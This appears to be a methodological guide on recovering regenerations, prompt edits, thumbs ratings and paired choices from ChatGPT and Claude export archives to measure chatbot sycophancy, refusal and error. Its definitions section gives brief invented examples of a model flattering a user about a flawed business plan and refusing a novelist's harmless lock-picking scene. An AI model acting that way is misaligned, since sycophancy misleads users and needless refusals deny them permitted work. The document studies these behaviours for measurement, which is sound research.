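# Regenerations, edits, thumbs ratings and paired choices in chatbot exports as measures of sycophancy, refusal and error

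## What the traces are and what they are asked to measure

### Export archives and data donation

Chatbot services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok keep a history of each account's conversations, and the account holder can request a copy. This copy, called an export archive, is a set of files containing the conversations and other account data. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a legal right to such a copy. Most ChatGPT users can also request one from the settings menu. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the user receives a link to download a ZIP file, which can take up to seven days to arrive.

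Data donation is the voluntary transfer of an export archive to researchers, often for a small payment. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates at an American university each handed over a full account export for $10. This gave the researchers everything on record in those accounts, not only the conversations the students chose to show. Later projects are larger. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 171,264 conversations from 613 users of four chatbots. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses exports from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to examine the safety of the medical advice they received.

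Besides the conversations, a chatbot archive may contain traces, which are records that the user asked for another answer, rewrote a prompt, rated an answer or chose between two. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) lists a file of the answers that the user rated among the contents of a ChatGPT archive. Researchers may want to count traces to measure how often a chatbot flatters people, refuses their requests or misinforms them. Reading hundreds of thousands of answers is slow and expensive, whereas traces already record how users reacted at the time to answers to their own questions.

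Laboratory tests can also count sycophancy, refusals and errors, by sending the same set of prompts to successive models and scoring the answers, but they leave out the history between the chatbot and a particular person. ChatGPT users can let it remember things about them, write standing instructions and pick a personality such as Friendly or Candid. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* notes that a change to the personality settings takes effect across all of a user's chats at once. Two people who type the same sentence at the same time may therefore get different answers. The model can also change partway through a conversation, because old conversations continue on a newer model once OpenAI retires the one they began with. Sycophancy in particular may plausibly depend on what a person has told the chatbot over three months, and a test that sends a single prompt without that history cannot show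 whether it does.

WildChat, a large public collection of conversations, came from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs. Karnam and colleagues point out that nearly 95% of its users appear with a single conversation, and that people may change what they type when they know researchers are watching. By contrast, the donors in their study had used ChatGPT for their own purposes over an average of 714 days.

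### The four traces

A regeneration is another answer to the same prompt. On ChatGPT's website, the user clicks the retry icon under an answer and selects Try again. In some interfaces, the same icon opens a menu with more choices. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes one with the options Try Again, Add Details and More Concise. A user who picks More Concise wants a shorter answer and may not object to the content.

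A user edits a prompt by clicking the pencil icon beside a sent message, changing the wording and sending it again, which starts a new branch of the conversation from that point. GitHub (2025) recommended this feature of its coding assistant Copilot for fixing typos, adding context and trying different phrasings. When the edit fixes a typo, the mistake was the user's, and the first answer may have been as good as the prompt allowed. Researchers also need to separate prompt edits from rephrasings, in which the user rewords an earlier request in a new message or a new conversation. A rephrasing appears in the archive as ordinary text, so researchers can find it only by comparing messages.

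A thumbs rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* makes clear that rating is optional, so most of what a researcher can learn from the ratings depends on which users choose to give them. The rating is attached to a single answer even when the user's reason for it comes from earlier in the conversation, such as an instruction that the model stopped following four turns before.

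A paired choice is the user's selection between two answers that the product shows side by side. ChatGPT has shown the question "Which response do you prefer?", and Google's *Feedback* describes similar comparisons that appear occasionally in AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models. Users decide when to regenerate an answer, edit a prompt or give a thumbs rating, but the company decides when to present a paired choice. A retry therefore shows that the user had a reason to act, while a paired choice may well have come when the user was content and wanted to get on.

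One advantage of that timing is that the record depends less on the user's urge to complain. But a choice only compares one answer with the other. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user objects to choosing between two answers that differed by one capital letter and, at other times, between two that were both totally wrong. Another user, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, admits to skipping both answers or picking one at random when short of time. These individual complaints show that uninformative choices happen, but not how often.

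Product faults can also produce traces. ChatGPT has asked users whether a second reply was better than, worse than or the same as the first. In *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, a user reports that this question sometimes appeared when the first reply had failed to load.

### Sycophancy, refusal and error

The target behaviour is whatever a study wants to count in the model's answers. Three are at issue here.

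Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that puts the user's approval ahead of accuracy or sound judgement. For example, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with an addition error in its revenue table, and the model says the plan is ready for investors.

A model refuses when it declines to do all or part of what the prompt asks. For example, a novelist might ask for a scene in which a burglar picks a lock, and the model might reply that it cannot help with breaking into buildings. This definition covers both justified and mistaken refusals. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* that its safeguards, which may block some higher-risk biology and cybersecurity requests, can occasionally affect legitimate ones. A study therefore has to state whether it counts all refusals or only the mistaken ones.

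An error is a false statement or a failed task, judged by a standard outside the conversation. For example, a model makes an error if it converts 350 degrees Fahrenheit to 157 degrees Celsius, because the correct figure is about 177.

The categories overlap. If the owner of the business plan insists that the table is right and the model agrees, the answer is both sycophantic and wrong, and the coding rules must specify whether it counts once or twice.

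None of these definitions mentions how the user feels. Dissatisfaction is a state of the user, while sycophancy, refusal and error are properties of the answer, and either can occur without the other. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) treat the user message "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the answer had not fully met the request, though the plot may have contained no errors. In the conversation logs they studied, people also tended to praise the model when it went along with an improper request. Anyone who took praise as a mark of good behaviour would count those bad answers as good.

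A trace records something the user did, so it is better evidence of the user's state of mind than of the answer's quality. Inferring quality from a trace takes a different argument for each of sycophancy, refusal and error. The difference between the user's reaction and the answer's quality is hardest to ignore for sycophancy, because a sycophantic answer tends to please.

### From behaviour to donated record

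A researcher can count a case only if the model behaves in some way, the user notices, minds and acts, the product records the act, the archive keeps the record, and the user donates the archive. The wrong oven temperature shows how easily a case can be missed at one of these steps.

The user sets the oven to the chatbot's mistaken 157 degrees, the cake comes out soft in the middle, and the user blames the recipe. They therefore leave no sign of the error in the data. This is probably common, since people tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of the reply. A user who spots the mistake may not mind, because the oven door has a conversion chart on it, and may also leave no sign of the error.

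A user who does mind may still leave none of these traces. They can shut the laptop, look the figure up elsewhere, or write back that the answer should have been 177. That reply is in the archive as text, and Liu and colleagues study such replies, but it is not a regeneration, an edit, a rating or a choice. Sometimes the product removes the option to edit or retry. In the forum thread *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a user found that they could do neither with earlier messages after sending a new one. Under that design, a baker who discovers the problem an hour and three messages later can no longer retry the answer that caused it.

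Conversations in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat mode never appear in the history. For other conversations, what users see on screen doesn't reliably show what the company stores. In *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, people who had lost access to their earlier edits gathered that the data was still there. Data that a company stores is also not necessarily included in the export. Anthropic keeps the whole conversation around a thumbs rating in its own systems for up to five years, but this doesn't by itself add anything to the file that a Claude user downloads.

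Exports also omit some conversations. OpenAI warns that an export cannot restore deleted chats, and some users delete chats in reaction to the product. One user writes in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* that they delete the chat whenever a paired choice appears, so their export lacks the conversations that annoyed them most. Members of ChatGPT Business and Enterprise workspaces cannot export their own data, which removes a good deal of office use. Platforms also differ in which fields they include. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* leaves a field blank when a chatbot did not supply it, and a careless script will treat that blank as "no" instead of "unknown".

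Finally, users have to donate their history, and most do not. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports on an earlier donation study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible people, about 27%, completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. Some have good reason to hold back. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned that confidential content might still leak, and that nobody could delete a donated history on request because the researchers kept no link between person and file.

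Among users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate their chats, and people with higher well-being were less likely to. Participants could also black out sensitive passages before donating. Karnam and colleagues required donors to share their conversations but made the file of ratings optional, so donors could withhold their thumbs ratings.

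If each of the six steps after the wrong answer happened half the time, given that the earlier ones had happened, one such answer in 64 would reach the researcher with a trace attached. Researchers could correct for a constant loss of that size by multiplying by 64, but the loss varies with what they are counting. Users easily notice a refusal but often miss an error. They may also miss sycophancy, and even those who recognise the flattery may not mind it or may reward it with a thumbs-up. Traces also appear when the model has done nothing wrong, because people regenerate out of curiosity and edit to fix typos.

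### Sensitivity, positive predictive value and rating propensity

Three terms describe how well a trace tracks a target behaviour. Sensitivity is the share of answers with the target behaviour that carry the trace, such as the share of wrong answers that got a thumbs-down. Positive predictive value is the share of answers with the trace that show the target behaviour, such as the share of thumbs-down answers that are wrong. Rating propensity is the probability that a user rates a given answer, whether up or down.

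An invented set of 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, makes the terms concrete.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Thumbs-up | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| No rating | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Users gave a thumbs-down to 8 of the 50 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 16%. Of the 20 answers that got a thumbs-down, 8 were wrong, a positive predictive value of 40%. Users rated 50 of the 1,000 answers, an average rating propensity of 5%, but they rated 20% of the wrong answers and only about 4% of the correct ones.

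A researcher who has the ratings but does not know which answers were wrong can see that 2% of all answers, and 40% of rated answers, got a thumbs-down. The true error rate is 5%, which cannot be worked out from the ratings alone. Despite its low sensitivity, the trace is useful to someone who only wants examples of errors, who will find them far faster among the 20 thumbs-down than by reading answers at random. Estimating the error rate requires an audit sample of answers drawn at random, with and without traces, and coded by people who do not see the traces.

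## Recovering the traces from an export file

### The files in a ChatGPT archive

OpenAI lists the contents of a ChatGPT archive only in outline: a browser viewer (index.html), the conversations in JSON (a text format for structured data), and other account data in CSV or other formats. The viewer includes explanations of the files, which are worth reading before writing any code. Researchers mostly depend on third-party documentation for file names and fields. It comes from developers of archive-reading tools, who describe the archives they have opened and don't always agree.

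ChatGPT exports used to store all conversations in one file, conversations.json. Marty's *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* reports that in mid-February 2026 exports began to contain several numbered files, such as conversations-000.json and conversations-001.json, which may have broken older scripts. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* confirms that larger exports may contain numbered files.

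The files' exact names and locations vary. *ChatGPT Export Format*, the documentation of a third-party converter, lists conversations-0.json in the top folder. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a web tool that accepts ChatGPT archives, gives the current location as personal/conversations/conversations.json. A script should therefore search every folder for JSON files whose names begin with "conversations" and load all of them. If a heavy user's archive has eight such files and the script reads only one, it will miss most of the history without showing an error.

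A third source, PAM's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, comes from a project that converts chat histories into a common format, and it warns that providers may change their exports without notice. The files that matter most for traces are these:

| File | Contents | Documented by |
|---|---|---|
| conversations.json, or numbered files | Conversations, including the message trees | OpenAI and third parties |
| message_feedback.json | Thumbs ratings | Third parties |
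| shared_conversations.json | Conversations shared by link | OpenAI's *Data Export* and third parties |
| export_manifest.json | Path and size of every exported file | Third parties |

The export layout can change during a study. *Open-source tool for improving ChatGPT data exports* reports tests on archives from August 2026, which still had the older viewer, chat.html. OpenAI now says that earlier exports may contain chat.html. Researchers who collect donations over half a year should expect several layouts and record the date of each export.

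Downloads can also fail. In *ChatGPT data export ZIP downloads are incomplete/corrupted and cannot be extracted*, a user downloaded an export three times, got three files of different sizes and could open none of them. An archive that opens but lacks a conversation file is a worse problem, because its donor looks like someone who used the chatbot less. If the archive has a manifest, a script can compare the listed sizes with the files on disk before counting anything.

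### The message tree

Each conversation in these files is a message tree. The `mapping` field holds the nodes, and `current_node` holds the ID of one of them. According to *Data Models*, another page of the converter's documentation, a node has an ID, a parent, a list of children and usually a message. The root has neither a parent nor a message. Each message has an author role (user, assistant, system or tool), content, usually a creation time, and a weight of 1.0 if visible or 0.0 if hidden.

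Nodes with the same parent are siblings. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, explains that siblings arise when a user regenerates an answer, which adds a second assistant node beside the first, or edits a prompt, which starts a new branch from that point. The converter's documentation mentions only edits as a cause of branches, so a researcher who relied on it alone might not look for regenerations.

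Exports seem to keep abandoned branches. In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, wthrhonda211 reports that more than 300 later messages vanished from the screen after an edit to an early prompt. Someone with the same problem first replied that the export showed only the final version, but a follow-up reported that conversations.json contained the missing branches. This check covers only one account, but it agrees with the description in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

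Researchers often discard the branches when they clean the data. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes a single path through each tree. The dataset for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* has five columns: user, session title, session ID, timestamp and text. The dataset for *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* has one column for the student's text and another for the model's reply. Neither dataset has a column for a message's parent. These choices suited the researchers' questions, but nobody can reliably count regenerations from the cleaned tables.

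A team that wants traces therefore has to ask donors for the original JSON. In the delusional-spirals study, ten of the 19 participants supplied it, while eight sent PDFs or Word documents, which lack the links between messages. Donors don't have to share everything in the JSON. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a script on the donor's own computer removed names, email addresses and other personal information before the upload. Such a script can leave the node IDs, parent links and timestamps untouched.

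### Which answer a rating belongs to

A user gives a thumbs rating to one answer, but the documentation conflicts on whether the archive records which one. The sample record in *ChatGPT Export Format* contains its own ID, a conversation ID, the rating and a time. *Data Models* adds a user ID, but neither includes a message ID. However, *chatgpt_to_markdown.models*, a page from the same project, describes the ratings as "keyed by message ID", and Karnam and colleagues describe the ratings file as a list of the answers the user rated. OpenAI's help page on exports does not mention the file.

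Both descriptions could be right, because the raw file could contain a message ID that the converter drops. The converter's model of a rating declares five fields, and Pydantic, the software library it uses, ignores undeclared fields by default. The rating's own ID might also be the ID of the rated message, although the placeholder in the sample record, "fb-uuid", suggests a separate identifier.

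Anyone with an archive can check whether a rating links to an exact message by looking for a message ID in message_feedback.json, then searching the named conversation for a node whose ID matches the rating's own. If either search succeeds, the link is exact. The raw file is also worth reading because PAM lists text descriptions alongside the ratings, and the converter has no field for them.

If both searches fail, the rating can be linked only to a conversation, not to a particular answer. That is enough when the conversation has only one answer, but the conversations Karnam and colleagues collected average six turns, so there will often be several candidates. The time of the rating can rule some out. Suppose a conversation has answers at 20:30, 20:36, 20:40 and 20:55, and the user gave a thumbs-down at 20:41. The 20:55 answer did not exist yet, which leaves three. The 20:40 answer is the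 most likely, but the user may have scrolled up to rate an earlier one. A researcher can record the link as a guess and test whether the results change when such links are left out.

The timestamps need converting to a common format first. According to *Data Models*, messages use Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, while ratings use a written date and time. The sample rating's time, 20:41:07 UTC on 19 January 2026, is 1768855267 in Unix time, ignoring the fraction of a second.

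### Whether the archive includes paired choices

Older archives may contain a file named model_comparisons.json, whose name suggests that it records choices between answers. The file is not in the list that Karnam and colleagues give for exports donated between July 2025 and January 2026, in PAM's list from February 2026, or in *ChatGPT Export Format*, which describes the newer numbered files. So there is no documented evidence that current archives include a separate file of paired choices.

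Exports may contain paired choices even though these lists don't mention them. *ChatGPT Export Format* also omits the file of shared conversations, which OpenAI says is in the export. A file of paired choices would also be easy to miss if only users who had made a choice received it. A team should search each archive's manifest for unfamiliar file names before concluding that paired choices are missing. If it finds no such file, it should record the number of paired choices as unknown rather than zero.

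The two answers in a paired choice might also be in the message tree. Both respond to the same prompt, so the software may well store them as siblings, and a script would then count a regeneration that the user never requested. Creation times may distinguish the two cases, because the product shows paired answers together, whereas a user who regenerates has usually spent at least a few seconds on the first answer. Suppose an archive has 40 prompts with exactly two answers each, and in 12 cases the answers were created less than a second apart. The researcher can report between 28 and 40 regenerations until someone finds out how the product stores paired answers. If it stores only the chosen answer, the tree has no record of the choice.

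### The extraction algorithm

The following procedure recovers regenerations, prompt edits and ratings from a ChatGPT archive. It assumes the fields described above.

1. Load every conversation file and combine the conversations into one list. Check that no conversation ID occurs twice.

2. Decide which nodes to keep. These are the prompts that the user typed and the answers that the user could read. Drop the root, all system and tool messages, and any message with a weight of 0.0 or a flag that hides it from the conversation.

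3. Drop the remaining messages that only look like prompts or answers. In *Data Models*, the model's reasoning has the role "assistant" and the content type "thoughts", while a user's standing instructions have the role "user" and the type "user_editable_context". A filter that checks only the role would count the first as an answer and the second as a prompt. Interim messages in the channel called "commentary" should go too.

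4. Reconnect the tree. From each remaining node, climb the parent links to the nearest node that was kept, and treat that node as the new parent. If there is none, attach the node to the root.

5. Group the siblings. Prompts with the same new parent are versions of one prompt, and answers below the same prompt are versions of one answer. A prompt with *k* answers has *k* − 1 regenerations, and a prompt with *k* versions has *k* − 1 edits.

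6. Sort each group by creation time. The earliest node is the original. If a time is missing, mark the order as unknown.

7. Start at current_node and follow the original parent links up to the root. Mark every node on the way as part of the current path.

8. Join the ratings to the answers, and record whether each link is exact or a guess.

9. Write one row for each answer, with its conversation ID, prompt ID, version number, position on or off the current path, and rating.

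Step 4 matters because dropped nodes often sit between a prompt and its answer. When ChatGPT searches the web, the tree may run from the prompt through a search request and its results to the final text. If the user regenerates that answer, the two final texts have different parents, and a script that looks only for direct siblings misses the regeneration. Once step 4 has removed the intermediate nodes, both texts have the prompt as their parent. If an answer's new parent is another answer, the two are parts of one reply and the script should join them.

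Hidden messages shouldn't count as prompts or answers, but they are worth keeping in a separate file. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* notes that they can influence the visible reply. Someone coding for sycophancy would want to know if a user had told ChatGPT to be encouraging, because the user may then have requested a warm answer.

In step 5, a script should also compare the texts of the prompt versions, because a user can open the edit box, change nothing and send the message again. The tree may then contain two identical prompts with one answer each. Under the definitions used here, that is a regeneration because the prompt has not changed. Ignoring leading and trailing spaces makes the comparison more reliable.

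Some conversations may have no current_node. In such cases the delusional-spirals team followed the deepest branch, the one with the most steps between the root and its last node. That rule would pick the abandoned branch in a case like wthrhonda211's, where the abandoned branch had more than 300 messages below the edited prompt and the new branch had only just begun. Choosing the branch with the most recent message avoids this problem.

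### A worked tree

A baker asks ChatGPT to convert 350°F to Celsius (U1). The first answer is 157 degrees (A1), which looks low, so the baker regenerates it and gets 177 (A2). The baker then edits the prompt to ask about the oven shelf as well (U2), and ChatGPT gives the right temperature and recommends a shelf (A3). The conversation also has an empty root and a hidden system message, S.

| Node | Parent | Children | Created | Content |
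|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | S | none | none |
| S | Root | U1, U2 | 10:00:00 | Hidden system message |
| U1 | S | A1, A2 | 10:00:01 | What is 350 degrees Fahrenheit in Celsius? |
| A1 | U1 | none | 10:00:04 | 157 degrees |
| A2 | U1 | none | 10:01:10 | 177 degrees |
| U2 | S | A3 | 10:03:00 | What is 350 degrees Fahrenheit in Celsius, and which shelf should I use? |
| A3 | U2 | none | 10:03:05 | 177 degrees, on the middle shelf |

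Steps 2 and 3 drop the root and S, and step 4 attaches U1 and U2 to the root. These two prompts form a group, which counts as one edit. A1 and A2 form a group below U1, which counts as one regeneration. A3 is the only answer below U2, so it adds no regeneration.

The field current_node contains the ID of A3. A3's parent is U2, whose parent is S, whose parent is the root. Once the hidden and empty nodes are removed, the current path consists of U2 and A3. Anyone who reads only that path sees a single prompt with a correct answer and misses the conversation's only error.

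A parser that flattens the tree makes a different mistake. It ignores the parent links and lists every message in sequence as U1, A1, A2, U2, A3. ChatGPT then seems to have replied twice in a row, first with 157 and then with 177, as though it had corrected itself. U2 is an edit, but it looks like a new message in which the user rephrased the question.

| Method | Prompts | Answers | Regenerations | Edits | Wrong answers |
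|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Current path | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat list | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Scripts that flatten archives are easy to find online. *Convert Openai ChatGPT exported data to csv* (remorses, 2024) loops over the entries in `mapping` without following the links between them, and by default it stops at ten messages per conversation. This makes it unsuitable for counting traces, though it may be enough for skimming old chats in a spreadsheet.

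The error rate in this example is one in three if a study counts every answer, or zero in one if it counts only the answer on the current path. A study of how often ChatGPT gives wrong answers needs all three. The current path is closer to what the user was left with at the end, although the baker did see the other answers.

### The current path and the preferred answer

The current path shows only which branch was last active, not which answer the user preferred. Suppose a novelist asks for a burglary scene, gets a refusal, regenerates it, gets a second refusal and closes the tab. If the newest answer becomes active, current_node will point to the second refusal, even though the novelist liked it no better than the first.

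The current path can also contain an answer that the user rejected. A user may regenerate a good answer to see whether they can get a better one, decide that the first was better, and copy it into an email without returning to it in the chat. If the user switches back to the first version, current_node may or may not move with the display. The third-party pages describe the field as a pointer to the active or primary path but don't list the actions that change it.

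A longer continuation is somewhat better evidence. If a user switches back to A1 and sends ten more messages below it, A1 was at least good enough to continue from. But the user may have gone back for a reason unrelated to the answer's quality, such as recovering an earlier discussion. The reasons for regenerating and editing need to be coded separately.

### Claude archives

Claude archives have a simpler structure, according to third parties. PAM's *Anthropic / Claude* lists four files: conversations, memories, projects and users. Each conversation has a chat_messages list, in which every message has an ID, a sender, text and timestamps. The page describes Claude conversations as linear and mentions no parent field or ratings file.

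PAM checked this description against one export of 90 conversations from about February 2026. That sample can show what an ordinary conversation looks like, but it can show what happens to superseded versions only if the owner had regenerated some answers or edited some prompts. Otherwise, the conversations would be linear whether or not exports keep superseded versions.

A second third-party source, the program file *claude_ai_export.rs*, also reads chat_messages as a flat list, and its comments refer to an archive of 1,488 conversations. The program does not read a parent or rating field. This is weak evidence that the fields are absent, because a program that only imports text would not need them.

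It is therefore still unconfirmed whether a Claude archive keeps superseded answers, earlier versions of prompts or thumbs ratings. A researcher with an archive can search the raw JSON for any field that refers to a parent message, and for two consecutive messages from the same sender, which might be alternative versions in a single list. Until someone finds such records, comparisons of ChatGPT and Claude users should treat Claude's regenerations as unknown.

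### Deleted and temporary chats

*How People Use ChatGPT* describes the export as a complete, timestamped history of a user's conversations. But the export omits deleted chats, so it can be complete only for conversations that still exist when the user requests it.

Two exports from the same account can reveal some deletions. *Open-source tool for improving ChatGPT data exports* compares two archives to find conversations that are new or have changed. Researchers can reverse the comparison to find conversations that have disappeared. If a conversation is in the March archive but not the April one, the user probably deleted it. The method misses any conversation that the user started and deleted between the two exports.

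A second possible clue is a rating in message_feedback.json for a conversation that is missing from all the conversation files. The user may have deleted the conversation, but an incomplete download would leave the same gap, so the researcher should rule that out first.

OpenAI's help page on exports does not mention temporary chats, so the archive may not include them. A donor who uses Temporary Chat for embarrassing or medical questions may appear never to have asked any.

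People with university or employer accounts may be unable to export their data. In ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, exports are off until an administrator allows them, and workspaces with a data residency setting cannot export at all. OpenAI also warns people to download their data before moving a personal workspace into a managed one, because they may lose access to an earlier export link once the personal workspace is gone. A student who moved last year may therefore be able to donate only part of their history.

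### The test-account check

Because the documentation is incomplete, the surest way to learn what an export preserves is to create known traces and look for them. A team opens a new account, performs a list of actions, logs the time and text of each, and requests an export. Someone who has not seen the list then runs the extraction script, and the team compares the results with the log.

The list should include the cases most likely to go wrong:

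| Action on the test account | What to look for in the archive |
|---|---|
| Regenerate one answer twice | Three answers below one prompt |
| Regenerate an answer that used web search | One regeneration after the script has dropped the search messages |
| Edit the first prompt, then a later one | Two groups with two prompts each |
| Resend a prompt from the edit box unchanged | Two identical prompts, or two answers below one prompt |
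| Rate two answers in one conversation, one up and one down | A field that links each rating to its answer |
| Change a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down | One record or two |
| Switch back to an older answer and leave | The ID in current_node |
| Delete a chat that contains a rating | Any remaining record of the rating |
| Hold a temporary chat | Any message from it |

The team should perform the actions both on the website and in the phone app. It should also request one export from the ChatGPT settings and another through OpenAI's Privacy Portal, a separate page for data requests, because the two files may differ. The download link from the settings export expires 24 hours after it arrives, so someone needs to check the inbox regularly.

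If the log contains 20 regenerations and the script finds 17, the first step is to search the raw JSON for the other three. If they are there, the script missed them. If they are absent, the archive has lost them, and 17 out of 20, or 85%, is a first estimate of the share that survives.

Even a perfect score doesn't rule out losses. If every regeneration had the same independent chance *p* of going missing, the probability of finding all 20 would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%, so 20 out of 20 is still compatible with losing around one in seven. With 60 out of 60, the limit drops to about 5%. Losses probably cluster in particular situations, such as one version of the phone app, so testing ten different situations is more useful than repeating the easiest one 60 times.

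The team should repeat the check whenever the archive's layout changes, and at least at the beginning and end of data collection. A second export of the same test account, a few months after the first, would show whether old branches disappear.

Testers cannot produce a paired choice on demand, so whenever one appears, they should save both answers and note which they picked. They should then search the next export for the two texts. One logged case can show whether both answers are in the tree as siblings and whether current_node leads to the chosen one.

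## Coding regenerations and rewritten prompts

### Reasons for a second version

After a script finds a regeneration or a prompt edit, someone has to work out why the user made it, because the message tree looks much the same whether the first answer was wrong or the user wanted a second idea.

| Reason | Example | Usual act |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | The answer gives the wrong time for a train | Either |
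| Refusal | The model declines to explain how a lock works | Either |
| Wish for variety | The user wants more names for a café | Regeneration |
| Typo | The user asked for "desert recipes" | Edit |
| Changed request | A three-day trip has become a four-day trip | Edit |
| Technical failure | The answer stops in the middle of a sentence | Regeneration |
| Trial of another model | The user wants to compare two models | Regeneration |

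Only the first two reasons point to something the model did wrong, and even a bad answer doesn't always contain an error. The user may have found the answer too long or too stiff.

Edits often change the request itself. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, compared successive versions of story prompts in WildChat and had a language model label 165,846 changes. About 40% altered the plot, and about 15% altered only the wording. Human reviewers accepted 91% of a sample of 100 labels. People who write stories probably change their minds more than people who ask about tax, so these shares shouldn't be applied to other uses. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), which tests a chat interface with an editable history, uses three scenarios that can arise in any long task, even without a bad answer: correcting something said earlier, adding a constraint, and removing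 material that the conversation no longer needs.

Technical faults can also cause regenerations. In *Assistant regenerate button returns the previous response*, a user of the chatbot Kagi Assistant reports that the regenerate button instantly brought back the same text. Anyone who then pressed it three more times would have made four regenerations because of that one fault.

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to have observed the regenerate button itself, so nobody can say with confidence how common each reason for regenerating is. Most work infers repeats from the text of users' messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in a release of WildChat with over a million conversations. It classed 4.77% of them as repeats of the same prompt with nothing added. That figure covers only repeats sent as messages, which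 people don't need to send if they press the button.

### A coding scheme

The unit of coding is a pair of consecutive versions, either two answers to one prompt or two versions of a prompt together with the answer to the earlier one. Coders record five observations about the pair before choosing a reason.

For a rewritten prompt, a script first lists the words that the user removed and added, using Python's difflib library, as Deshmukh and colleagues also do. Coders note whether these words fix a spelling, add a requirement, replace the subject or restate the same request. For a regeneration, the script compares the two answers instead, since identical answers suggest a fault.

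The second is the time between the creation of the first answer and the next version. An ordinary silent reading speed is 240 words a minute, or four words a second. A user who regenerates a 450-word answer after 20 seconds has probably read no more than 80 words of it, so the cause was probably something visible at once, such as a refusal or the wrong language. The test account described earlier can show whether the recorded time marks the start or the end of an answer, which matters when a long answer takes half a minute to appear.

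Third, coders record whether the first answer was complete, cut off, empty, partly refused or fully refused.

The fourth observation is which model wrote each version. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* points out that ChatGPT's JSON files identify the exact model, so a script can compare the names for the two versions. Different names suggest a trial, unless OpenAI retired the first model between the two versions.

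The last thing to code is what the user did next, such as continuing from the new version, going back to the old one, asking for another, complaining, saying thanks or leaving. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which codes software developers' messages to an AI assistant, counts moving smoothly to the next step as satisfaction, and a complaint, a correction or a new error caused by the assistant's suggestion as dissatisfaction. It also treats an apology from the assistant as a sign that the user has just complained, which would be misleading if the model apologises whenever someone asks "Are you sure?"

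Coders then go down the following list and stop at the first code that fits.

| Code | Evidence for it | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | The first answer is empty, cut off or identical to the second | A refusal that appears as an error message |
| Refusal | The first answer declines all or part of the request | A changed request, if the user adds a justification |
| Typo | Only spelling, punctuation or an obviously missing word changes | A bad answer that the typo caused |
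| Changed request | The new prompt contains a requirement that the old one did not imply | A bad answer, if the user is spelling out what they meant all along |
| Bad answer | The edit or the user's next message names a fault in the first answer | A changed request |
| Trial of another model | The prompt is the same, the model differs, and the first was still available | A bad answer |
| Variety | The request is open-ended, and the user picks from or combines several complete versions | A bad answer |
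| Unclear | Nothing above fits | |

Coders should use "unclear" freely. Suppose a team codes 200 regenerations and finds that 50 were prompted by a refusal or a bad answer, 60 had other reasons and 90 are unclear. The share prompted by a refusal or a bad answer then lies between 25% and 70%. If coders had to guess, the 90 unclear cases would be counted under the other codes, and the result would look far more precise than it is.

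Coders who assign reasons for regenerations and rewritten prompts should not check whether the first answer was correct. If they look up a train time, find that the answer was wrong and therefore choose "bad answer", the code will match the error rate because they used the error to assign it. Someone else should judge correctness, without seeing the traces. The refusal code establishes only that a refusal came first, not that it caused the regeneration. A user may regenerate a partial refusal because the part that the model did answer was dull.

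Some systems combine such clues into one score. *TRACE* (2026), which looks for dissatisfied users in conversations with AI agents, gives thumbs-down ratings, tool failures and abrupt endings a weight of 1.0, and gives signals in the text, including rephrasing, 0.8 or 0.5. It multiplies each weight by the detector's confidence and flags the conversation if the highest result reaches 0.7. A signal weighted 0.8 needs a confidence of at least 87.5%, and one weighted 0.5 cannot trigger the flag alone. This may work well for choosing conversations for an engineer to read, but it is a poor way to measure refusals because a crashed database and a declined request can get the same score. The weight for abrupt endings is also high given that people often leave once they have what they came for.

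### Three cases

These cases are invented.

A woman asks for a limerick for her father's retirement party and gets a complete answer. She regenerates it four times with the same model, waiting about 25 seconds each time, and then writes, "Use the second one but change the last line." These regenerations are coded as "variety" because the request is open-ended, she had time to read every version, and she built on one of them. They belong to one episode, and counting them as four separate complaints would be a mistake because she probably wasn't complaining.

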